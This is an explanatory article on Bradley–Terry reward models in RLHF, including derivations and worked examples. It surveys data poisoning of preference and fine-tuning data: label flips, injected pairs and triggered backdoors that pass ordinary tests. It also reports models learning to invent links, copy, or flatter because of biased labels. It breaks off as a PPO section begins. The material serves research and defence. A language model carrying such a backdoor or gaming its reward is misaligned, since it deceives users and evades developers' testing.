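# Bradley–Terry reward models in RLHF, and how poisoned training data changes the learned policy

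## Preference training and data poisoning: the basic terms

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. People mark which of two responses they prefer. A second model learns to give responses numerical scores that predict these choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to write high-scoring responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recommend RLHF for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as rules. Their paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method's use at the AI company Anthropic.

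Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data to change how the resulting model behaves. An attacker has several opportunities to do this in RLHF because much of the data comes from people the developer barely knows, such as hired annotators, contributors to public datasets, and users of the finished product.

### Policies, demonstrations and rewards

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Multiplying these probabilities across a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model is therefore a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Training moves probability from some responses to others. It rarely reduces a response's probability to zero, so an assistant that refuses a dangerous request usually still has a small chance of complying.

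Developers begin with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from the internet. Most then apply *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses called demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this stage for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained this way. Contractors wrote the demonstrations, and the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model usually serves as the *reference policy*, meaning the model before preference training. Later training penalizes the policy for departing from this reference. This penalty is called the *KL penalty*, and giving it a smaller weight β allows a larger departure.

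A *preference pair* is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Developers use many of these pairs to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Only differences between rewards are meaningful. The *reward margin* is the reward of one response minus the reward of another to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparison, converts this margin into the probability that a person would prefer the first response.

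Several methods train the policy to match the preferences. Classic RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Best-of-N training samples N responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and fine-tunes on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### One preference pair, from the screen to the model

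Bai and colleagues built a chat window for their annotators. At each turn the worker types a message, two responses appear, and the worker picks one to continue with. (Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking, which breaks down into pairs.)

Suppose a worker asks for a bread recipe and gets two responses. Both give the same recipe, but one adds a link to a web page that does not exist. The worker picks the response with the link without clicking it. The dataset gains one record, which contains the prompt, the linked response marked as chosen, and the plain response marked as rejected. Bai and colleagues noticed that their workers often preferred responses with dead links.

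When the developer trains the reward model, this record slightly raises the score of the linked response and lowers the score of the plain one. One record has little effect among the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's first batch. But every other record in which a linked response won shifts scores the same way, and the reward model may learn to favor the link, since the winning responses have it in common.

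The policy then trains on many prompts, possibly including the bread question, and writes new responses to each. The reward model scores these responses without anyone reading them. Responses with links score slightly higher, so training makes links slightly more probable, both on bread and on subjects no annotator raised. The finished model may produce invented links even though nobody gave it a demonstration containing one.

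A label reversed on purpose would enter training the same way as this careless one, and it would not stand out much, because honest people often disagree about which response is better. Ouyang and colleagues report that their annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Anthropic researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of pairs.

### Preference data and generation data

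The worker's label ranked two existing texts, and labels like this are the core of preference data. *Generation data* means the demonstrations, responses and prompts from which the policy learns to write. The distinction matters for poisoning because someone who controls labels can make one existing text count as better than another, while someone who controls generation data can supply the text that the model imitates or choose the prompts it trains on.

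A single dataset often serves both purposes. For example, two poisoning studies, *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) and *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), also used the chosen responses from their preference pairs as demonstrations. The four pipelines compare as follows.

| Pipeline | Demonstrations for SFT | Prompts for training against the reward |
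|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | None | 137,000 from the preference data, 369,000 that a language model wrote |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Written separately by annotators | About 31,000, all from customers |
| Rando and Tramèr | Chosen responses from the preference data | From the preference data |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Chosen responses from the preference data | From the preference data |

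The same corrupted record can do different amounts of damage depending on the training pipeline. In the Rando and Tramèr set-up, swapping the labels on a pair also swaps the text that the model imitates during SFT. In the InstructGPT pipeline, the same swap would directly affect only the reward model.

### Flips, injections and backdoors

A *label flip* reverses which response in an existing pair is marked as chosen, without changing any text. An *injection* adds new pairs or demonstrations that the attacker wrote. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a theoretical study, makes much the same distinction between attacks that only manipulate labels and attacks that add or synthesise data. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also uses *label flipping* for attacks that replace the response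 in a demonstration, which adds new text to the dataset and so behaves more like an injection.

Poisoned data can change a model's behaviour on every prompt or only under a certain condition. Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted a model that mentions a particular company or group more often, and in a particular tone, whatever the prompt. A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt has a certain feature, the *trigger*. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a subject. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), prompts that touch on AI set off the planted behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, also lists backdoor poisoning and targeted poisoning of generative models separately from data poisoning in general.

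A backdoored model can pass ordinary tests because ordinary test prompts do not contain the trigger, and a tester who does not know the trigger can find it only by chance. The model learns normal behaviour from the clean examples, which still make up most of the training data, and different behaviour from the poisoned examples, but only for prompts with the added feature. A network of this size can learn both. Rando and Tramèr found that a reward model trained with 10% poisoned pairs ranked 74.1% of clean test pairs correctly, against 73.1% for one trained on clean data. *DPOison-VL* (2026) likewise reports consistently high accuracy on clean inputs for a model that handles images and text, trained on data that was 8% poisoned.

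Rando and Tramèr point out that searching the training data for harmful prompts does not help much either, because safety datasets contain harmful requests by design. A planted change that has no trigger can also go unnoticed if the tests don't cover its subject. When Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained false facts into a model in *LLM Hypnosis*, the model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark fell from 63.2% to 62.9%.

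The *poisoning rate* is the share of a training dataset that the attacker controls. The same attack can have a higher or lower rate depending on which dataset is counted. Baumgärtner and colleagues injected 3,500 pairs into a public dataset of about 349,000, a rate of 1%. But 2,000 of those pairs also contributed their chosen response to the SFT data, which is much smaller because it holds one reply per prompt, and there the rate was 5.1%. Sanderson and colleagues state their SFT rate as a share of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse, so their 2% is 90 examples, or under 0.4% of the full 24,500.

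The *attack success rate* is the share of test prompts on which the trained model shows the attacker's intended behaviour. To test a backdoor, researchers add the trigger to the test prompts and usually run the same prompts without it as a control. Papers differ in how they decide whether a response shows the behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues inspected responses by hand, while Hillel and colleagues used another language model to classify them and checked its classifications. Success rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

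A high poisoning rate does not guarantee a high attack success rate, even when the model has clearly learned the poisoned preferences. A model can rank a response above its alternative without being likely to generate similar text itself. In one experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, 10% of the DPO pairs were poisoned. After training, two models gave the attacker's response the higher probability in nearly all of those pairs, but the attack succeeded on only 30% of test prompts for one model and 7% for the other.

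### Where outsiders can reach the data

An annotator chooses the best of several responses written by the model but cannot edit them. During reinforcement learning, the policy writes new responses and the reward model scores them without an annotator. A malicious annotator's false labels can therefore affect the policy only through the reward model's scores for responses the annotator never saw. For this reason, Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning.

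One annotator may supply a large share of the data. When Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep, about 20 workers had produced roughly 80% of the comparisons collected so far, an average of 4% each. The team vetted workers on how well they wrote and did not filter them by the quality of their labels. OpenAI gave its roughly 40 contractors a screening test first. Such a test can catch carelessness, but someone who intends to cheat later has good reason to do well on it.

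Many annotators also write the prompts, so the person who ranks the responses can also put a trigger in the prompt, which makes a backdoor possible. The annotator still can't control the wording of any response. Whether the trigger reaches the policy's own training depends on the pipeline. Anthropic reused its annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning, and Rando and Tramèr assume this reuse in their attack. They also mention the obvious precaution of having one person write the prompt and another rank the responses. The InstructGPT pipeline used annotators' prompts to train the reward model but not for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts came from customers, with a cap of 200 per user, so a single account could supply at most about 0.6% of them. A customer could choose only the prompts, not the responses or labels.

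An attacker has far more control over records in a public preference dataset. Human comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers often download them, and anyone who manages to add records to such a dataset writes the prompt, both responses and the label. In the threat model of Baumgärtner and colleagues, the attacker cannot control the stage of training at which the developer uses the data, or the algorithm. Some of these datasets are already built from public input. Stanford Human Preferences, one of the two datasets in that study, takes its labels from up-votes and down-votes on the discussion site Reddit.

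Poisoning fine-tuning demonstrations gives an attacker the most direct control over the model's text. The attacker supplies a prompt and the exact response to it, and SFT trains the model to reproduce that response word by word, with no reward model in between. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers often obtain such data from third parties whose honesty they cannot fully check. The attacker's disadvantage is that SFT comes before preference training, which the attacker does not control and which may suppress the planted behaviour.

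Users' ratings are the easiest entry point for poisoned data, since anyone with an account can click thumbs up or down. In the threat model of Hillel and colleagues, the user chooses the prompt and the vote, while the model always writes the response. Annotators are in a similar position, but users act unsupervised and in huge numbers. Users can also influence the response considerably through their prompts. Feedback can be harmful even without a planned attack. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real logged conversation in which a user praised a model's responses after jailbreaking it, which means getting it to bypass its safety training through prompts. Training on that praise would reinforce the jailbroken model's behavior.

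How much a user's vote can influence the policy depends on how the developer uses it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in production, trained models to predict thumbs-up and found them unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. For instance, users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and goodbyes are common, so the predictor rewarded flattery. The developers kept the predictions only as extra scores for ranking sampled responses. Votes therefore still have some influence on which responses rank highest, but much less than if the policy were trained directly to maximize the predictions.

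## The Bradley–Terry model: from comparisons to scores

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two things than to rate either one out of ten. The Bradley–Terry model turns a set of these choices into one numerical score per item. Statisticians and psychologists developed it decades before anyone used it to train a language model.

### Origins, 1927–1959

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone wanted to measure sensations that have no natural unit. He had people compare objects, such as weights or samples of handwriting, two at a time. He assumed that each object produces a sensation whose strength varies randomly around a fixed average, and that people pick whichever object feels stronger. How often one object beats another then shows how far apart their averages are. In 1929 the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a similar model for chess. He gave each player a positive strength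 and set a player's chance of winning equal to that player's strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths.

According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), the subject then saw little work for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's formula in 1952, and it was named after them. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on the other options. Some papers therefore call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model.

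### The formula and the noise behind it

Let r_i be the logarithm of item i's strength. Zermelo's formula then becomes

P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the difference gives the log-odds form:

log [ P(i preferred to j) / P(j preferred to i) ] = r_i − r_j.

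Since log-odds add along a chain of comparisons, odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 8 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues use an argument from 1955 to show that this requirement is enough to derive the model.

The same formula follows from Thurstone's noisy sensations. Suppose a judge perceives the utility of item i as r_i + ε_i, where ε_i is a random error, and picks the item with the higher perceived utility. The judge then picks i over j whenever ε_j − ε_i is smaller than r_i − r_j. Thurstone gave the errors a normal distribution. If they instead follow independent Gumbel distributions (a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities), their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the probability of picking i is exactly σ(r_i − r_j). The two versions usually give very similar fits. Both assume that each item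 has one fixed score and that the errors have the same spread for every item, and these assumptions matter more than the choice of distribution.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) attributes the noise in preference labels to differences between annotators. Each response has a true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. On this interpretation, the label is random only because the developer does not know which annotator will see the pair.

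### Fitting the scores

In a reward model the items are responses y to a prompt x, and a network computes the score r(x, y). Developers choose the network's parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm of that probability and reversing its sign gives a loss to minimise, with one term for each preference pair:

loss = −log σ(m), where m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected).

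Here m is the reward margin. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard way to build a reward model. It amounts to logistic regression on differences between rewards.

The derivative of the loss with respect to m is −(1 − p), where p = σ(m) is the probability the model currently assigns to the label. A training step therefore pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected response's score down, each with a gradient of size 1 − p.

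| Margin before the step | Probability given to the label | Loss | Pull on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3 (model agrees) | 95.3% | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| 0 (undecided) | 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| −3 (model disagrees) | 4.7% | 3.05 | 0.953 |

The pair that the model gets wrong pulls 20 times as hard as the pair it gets right. This is sensible if the labels are correct, because training concentrates on the model's mistakes. But a false label on a pair that the model has already learned correctly pulls with nearly the maximum strength, while another true label on that pair adds almost nothing. The pull never exceeds 1, however much the model's prediction differs from the label.

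### What comparisons leave open

The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the scores' absolute values, and statisticians fix the zero point by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that one such convention is enough only if the comparisons link all the items, directly or through other items.

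RLHF data usually lack those links. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt have their own arbitrary zero point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition that adding any function f(x) of the prompt alone to the reward leaves every preference probability unchanged. So a reward of 4 for an answer about bread and 1 for an answer about taxes does not mean that the bread answer is better. The added amount does not change which response the policy should favour on a given prompt.

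Unanimous labels cause a different problem. If A beats B in all 100 comparisons, the pull 1 − p stays positive at every finite margin, so increasing the margin always lowers the loss toward zero, and no finite best fit exists. L. R. Ford showed in 1957 that, in general, a finite best fit exists only if, however one divides the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other.

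Preference datasets rarely come close to meeting this condition, because most pairs get only one label and are therefore unanimous. Fang and colleagues mention the usual remedy, a penalty on large scores, which guarantees a finite solution for any set of labels. Scoring all responses with one network can also limit the scores, because similar responses win some comparisons and lose others. The size of a reward margin therefore depends partly on the penalty and the network, as well as on how strongly people preferred the response.

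### A worked example with three responses

For example, a prompt might have three responses, A, B and C. A beats B in 80 of 100 comparisons, B beats C in 70 of another 100, and nobody has compared A with C.

The model can match both results exactly. The logarithm of 80-to-20 odds is 1.386, and the logarithm of 70-to-30 odds is 0.847. If C's score is set to 0, B's score is 0.847 and A's is 2.233. The odds of A beating C are then 4 × 2.33 = 9.33 to 1, so the model predicts that A beats C 90.3% of the time.

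Suppose annotators now compare A with C 100 times, and A wins only 60. The model must fit three results with only two free score differences. In the best fit, each response's expected total wins equal its actual total, which is 140 for A, 90 for B and 70 for C.

| Data | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs observed | 80% | 70% | not compared |
| Best fit | 80% | 70% | 90.3% |
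| Third pair observed at 60% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Best fit | 67% | 57% | 73% |
| Third pair observed at 30% | 80% | 70% | 30% |
| Best fit | 57% | 47% | 53% |

If A is preferred to C in 60% of comparisons, the model's prediction for each of the three pairs is off by 13 percentage points. Collecting ten times as many comparisons in the same proportions would give the same fit and the same errors.

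At 30% the preferences form a cycle, since A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. The fit now ranks C above B because C did so well against A, even though B won 70 of the 100 direct comparisons between B and C.

### From repeated comparisons to a reward network

In the example, each pair met 100 times. Sun and colleagues find similarly frequent comparisons in Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from different language models, with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But a typical preference dataset has N responses and only N/2 comparisons, so each response appears once. Estimating N separate scores would require at least on the order of N log N comparisons, and would still give no score for a response that the policy writes later.

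A reward network computes the score from features of the text instead, so a label on one response also affects the scores of similar responses. Sports statisticians use the same idea to predict a new team's strength from its composition or funding. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network's reward differences approach the true ones. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the true reward varies smoothly with the features, and that annotators rarely see pairs whose true rewards are far apart.

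Shared features also spread mistakes, as with the invented links. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if the better responses in a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, the network may reward detail or politeness on prompts where neither is relevant.

### Do people's preferences fit the model?

**Transitivity.** Any model that gives each item a score and predicts preferences only from score differences implies *strong stochastic transitivity*. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the worked example, A must beat C at least 80% of the time, so a rate of 60% breaks the rule even though the preferences form no cycle. The rule is demanding because the model has few numbers to adjust. For ten responses, it must fit 45 pairwise probabilities with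 only 9 free score differences.

According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), human preferences sometimes form cycles because people judge different comparisons by different qualities. A reader might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity, and C over A for brevity.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether inconsistencies in language models' choices could be sampling noise around a single ranking. The choices violated strong transitivity by more than noise would explain, for every combination of model and dataset (p < 0.01). One dataset was Moral Machine, a collection of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The result doesn't measure how often human annotators violate strong transitivity, but it matters to developers who use a language model's judgements as preference labels.

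Under Luce's axiom, the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. In the standard objection, a commuter takes the car and a red bus equally often, and the city then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The car and the red bus must keep equal odds, so the commuter would drive a third of the time under the axiom. But we would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses.

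A single pairwise label involves no third option, so the axiom becomes relevant in RLHF when annotators rank several responses at once, as the InstructGPT annotators did. Each of their rankings gave 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from one ranking may depend on one another, and Fang and colleagues describe a model that treats them as independent as misspecified but usable. A related weakness appears in the worked example's cycle, where results against A changed the fitted order of B and C.

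A reward model normally receives the prompt and the response but not the annotator's identity, so it gives a response the same score whoever is judging it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the label but isn't given to the reward model. In its example, an assistant advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather read about something else.

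Suppose, for example, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Users gain 1.2 units on average. But a comparison records only which option someone prefers, not by how much, so the information loses 80% of comparisons and its score is 1.386 below the alternative's.

In general, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that a response is preferred to the others. The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, that all pairs are compared equally often, and that the reward function can take any shape. Borda counting is an old voting rule that gives less weight to extreme preferences than averaging people's utilities does. That hurts the low-income students here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the people with the most extreme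 preferences could be dangerous too.

The two rankings agree if hidden context affects the utility of every response in the same way, for example by adding independent errors with the same normal distribution. Otherwise they can differ even when a majority prefers the response with higher average utility in every pair. No other fitting method would solve this in general, because comparisons alone do not contain enough information to recover average utilities.

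As in voting, annotators can also have a reason to lie. Suppose an annotator wants A to outscore its close rival B and knows that C is plainly worse than both. Falsely marking C as better than B lowers B's average and so helps A. The annotator doesn't need to write new text or label a pair that includes A.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then looked for hidden context in Anthropic's preference data, where annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used reward models to score a safe response and a jailbroken response to the same prompt. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the jailbroken response higher for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

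Their proposed remedy gives each response a distribution of possible scores and judges the response by the low end. The best version ranked the jailbroken response higher 13.4% of the time, down from 25.1% for the combined model, but accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without scoring by the low end, the same model ranked the jailbroken response higher 32.1% of the time. These percentages measure how reward models rank responses, not how often a finished chatbot complies with a jailbreak.

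*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that a developer cannot work out from pairwise labels which types of annotator there are, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary. Under the stronger assumption that the population consists of exactly two groups that each follow a Bradley–Terry model, comparisons among all pairs of five or more items are almost always enough to separate the groups, according to work that Fang and colleagues survey.

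### Does reward modelling need Bradley–Terry?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate preference probabilities to pick the best of several sampled responses, although they also proved a result in the Bradley–Terry model's favour. The reward model only needs to put the responses in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that.

They propose a simpler method that treats the two responses in each pair separately. It labels every chosen response as a win and every rejected response as a loss, trains an ordinary classifier to predict wins from a single prompt and response, and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. They compared this with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using six base models. Existing reward models labeled the comparisons in place of human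 annotators, with error rates between 5% and 38%. The team then sampled 500 responses per prompt and measured the quality of the top-scoring one.

The classifiers generally did better and lost less quality as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. Real preference data are probably noisier than that. Two annotators who were each wrong on fewer than 10% of pairs would disagree on fewer than 20%, and the InstructGPT annotators disagreed on 27.4%.

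The experiment provides little evidence about whether people's preferences fit the model, though. The simulated annotators used a single score per response and made errors according to a logistic curve, so they followed a Bradley–Terry model by construction. The classifiers still performed better, which suggests that they cope better with limited, noisy data. Picking the best of 500 responses tests only whether the reward model ranks them correctly. PPO also uses the size of the reward differences, so a reward model that gets only the ranking right may be less suitable for it.

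The same runs also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts, which both methods allow. These gave better reward models than the usual same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two responses to a prompt were similar in quality. Comparing across prompts also links the islands described earlier.

Few defenders claim that Bradley–Terry literally describes how people choose. Fang and colleagues compare its role in paired comparison to that of the normal distribution in statistics. Of all the models that match each item's total wins, it has the maximum entropy, which roughly means it adds the fewest further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends treating it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) defends keeping it alongside scores for separate qualities, by proving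 that reducing the error in individual scores also lowers a bound on how often the model misorders pairs.

Some researchers recommend collecting ratings instead of choices. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares the two approaches on HelpSteer2, a dataset whose responses have both ratings and pairwise preferences. Reward models trained to predict the ratings beat Bradley–Terry models by a large margin, whereas earlier work with models of about 70 billion parameters had found that the two performed similarly. The 2025 comparison is somewhat biased towards ratings, because the preference data leaves out pairs of responses that annotators could not tell apart.

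Several recent proposals keep pairwise labels but relax the Bradley–Terry model. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes Bradley–Terry training as sensitive to noisy data and adjusts the margin required between responses. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a response's quality as a probability distribution and recovers Bradley–Terry as a special case. Unlike these two, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) addresses cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It builds on the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles because it scores two responses jointly and requires only that swapping them reverses the score's sign.

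The drawback is that when preferences form a cycle, no response is best, so the policy no longer has a single score to maximise. One solution is to treat training as a game in which two players each try to produce the response people would prefer to the other's. Bradley–Terry remains the dominant approach, according to *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026), and it underlies both RLHF reward models and DPO.

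## Training a language model against the learned reward, 2017–2023

A reward model scores responses but doesn't generate them, so classic RLHF adds a stage that shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Researchers developed this combination of reward model and policy training for games and simulated robots before adapting it to language models.

### From game clips to summaries

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. Their reward model scored each moment of a clip, added up the scores, and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to the two totals. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the policy to maximise predicted reward, and the contractors compared clips of its latest behaviour. Researchers had previously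 learned rewards from comparisons only for much simpler tasks. In this study, about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a backflip, a task whose reward is hard to write by hand.

They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. This limits the damage a false label can do. When a label contradicts a reward margin of 6, the gradient of the plain Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1. With the 10% assumption, the magnitude is only 0.04, because the label is now more likely to be a random answer than a real preference. OpenAI's later language-model papers left this assumption out of their losses.

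*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, a 774-million-parameter language model from OpenAI. Annotators read an excerpt from a book and picked the best of four continuations, for instance the most vividly descriptive one. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model produced continuations that people preferred to the original model's 86% of the time.

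Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 of the annotators' choices, the policy mostly copied from the source text, which supplied 98% of the sentences in its summaries of news articles. Annotators still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 84% of cases. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some annotators were checking for copying to judge accuracy quickly. If so, their labels favoured copying, and the policy learned to copy although nobody had asked for it.

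### A reward head on a language model

The last layer of a language model turns the network's internal representation of the text so far into a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with a reward head, which combines the numbers in the network's final representation of a prompt and response into one score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave the head random initial weights and took the rest of the network from a model already trained to write summaries.

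In each training step, the same network scores both responses of a preference pair. The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between the scores, and its gradient adjusts both the head and the language model underneath it. Because the language model has already learned English in pretraining, the network only has to learn from the labels which features of a text are associated with being preferred.

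Some of the features a reward model learns are shortcuts, and the one trained by Stiennon and colleagues learned to favour length. They had annotators improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made a summary shorter, their larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

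Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank up to nine responses, so one response could appear in eight pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They fixed this by processing all pairs from a prompt together, so that each response contributed to only one update.

Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the scores, so developers set it by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the annotators' demonstrations averaged 0. Ziegler and colleagues also shifted their own scores, and rescaled them to have a variance of 1.

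### The objective and its optimum

The simplest objective would be to make the expected reward as high as possible. Ziegler and colleagues tried this with a reward for positive sentiment, and the policy wrote strings of exclamation marks and repeated adverbs. The usual objective therefore subtracts a cost for departing from the reference policy π_ref. For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

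E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over responses y that π writes. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The ratio inside the logarithm is how many times more likely the policy is to write a given response than the reference policy is. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the policy's own responses. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

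Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. In the book-continuation task, annotators judged only style, so the penalty was also needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

The objective has an exact solution. Multiply the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β), then divide by whatever constant makes the results add up to 1:

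π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

To see that π* is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this for r in the objective makes the reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on the policy. The divergence from π* is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective. This optimal policy satisfies π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

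Nobody can compute π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. In these experiments, GPT-2 wrote 24-token continuations from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there were more than 10^112 possible continuations. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for a small model by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). The policy they trained fell clearly short of this optimum after 2 million responses, though longer training closed most of the gap.

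In the same project, a bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the net effect was a policy that pursued negative sentiment in fluent language. Annotators had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it had finished. Reversing every label in a dataset of preference pairs also reverses the sign of the fitted scores, so it could be expected to have a similar effect.

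### What the optimum does to two responses

Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when one response's probability is divided by another's:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp((r_A − r_B)/β).

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels exactly, exp(r_A − r_B) equals the odds that people prefer A to B. Therefore

policy odds = reference odds × (preference odds)^(1/β).

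Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy writes A 70% of the time, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Annotators prefer A in 80% of comparisons, or odds of 4 to 1. With β = 0.5, the exponent 1/β is 2, so the trained policy's odds are 2.33 × 4² = 37.3 to 1, and it writes A 97.4% of the time.

| β | Factor applied to the reference odds | Policy odds, A to B | Share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
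| 2 | 2 | 4.67 | 82.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 9.33 | 90.3% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 37.3 | 97.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,048,576 | about 2.4 million | 99.99996% |

At β = 0.1 the policy produces B about once in 2.4 million responses, although a fifth of the labels favoured it. The objective raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β instead of reproducing their split, so when β is small, even a moderate majority makes the preferred response nearly certain.

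The relation holds for any two responses, however many others there are, but it assumes that the scores are still on the Bradley–Terry scale. Dividing all scores by 2 has the same effect as doubling β, so β values from papers that scale rewards differently aren't comparable. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In the continuation tasks, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

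### How PPO works

Classic RLHF approaches the optimum by trial and error because nobody can calculate it. The usual algorithm comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). For a language model, one round goes as follows.

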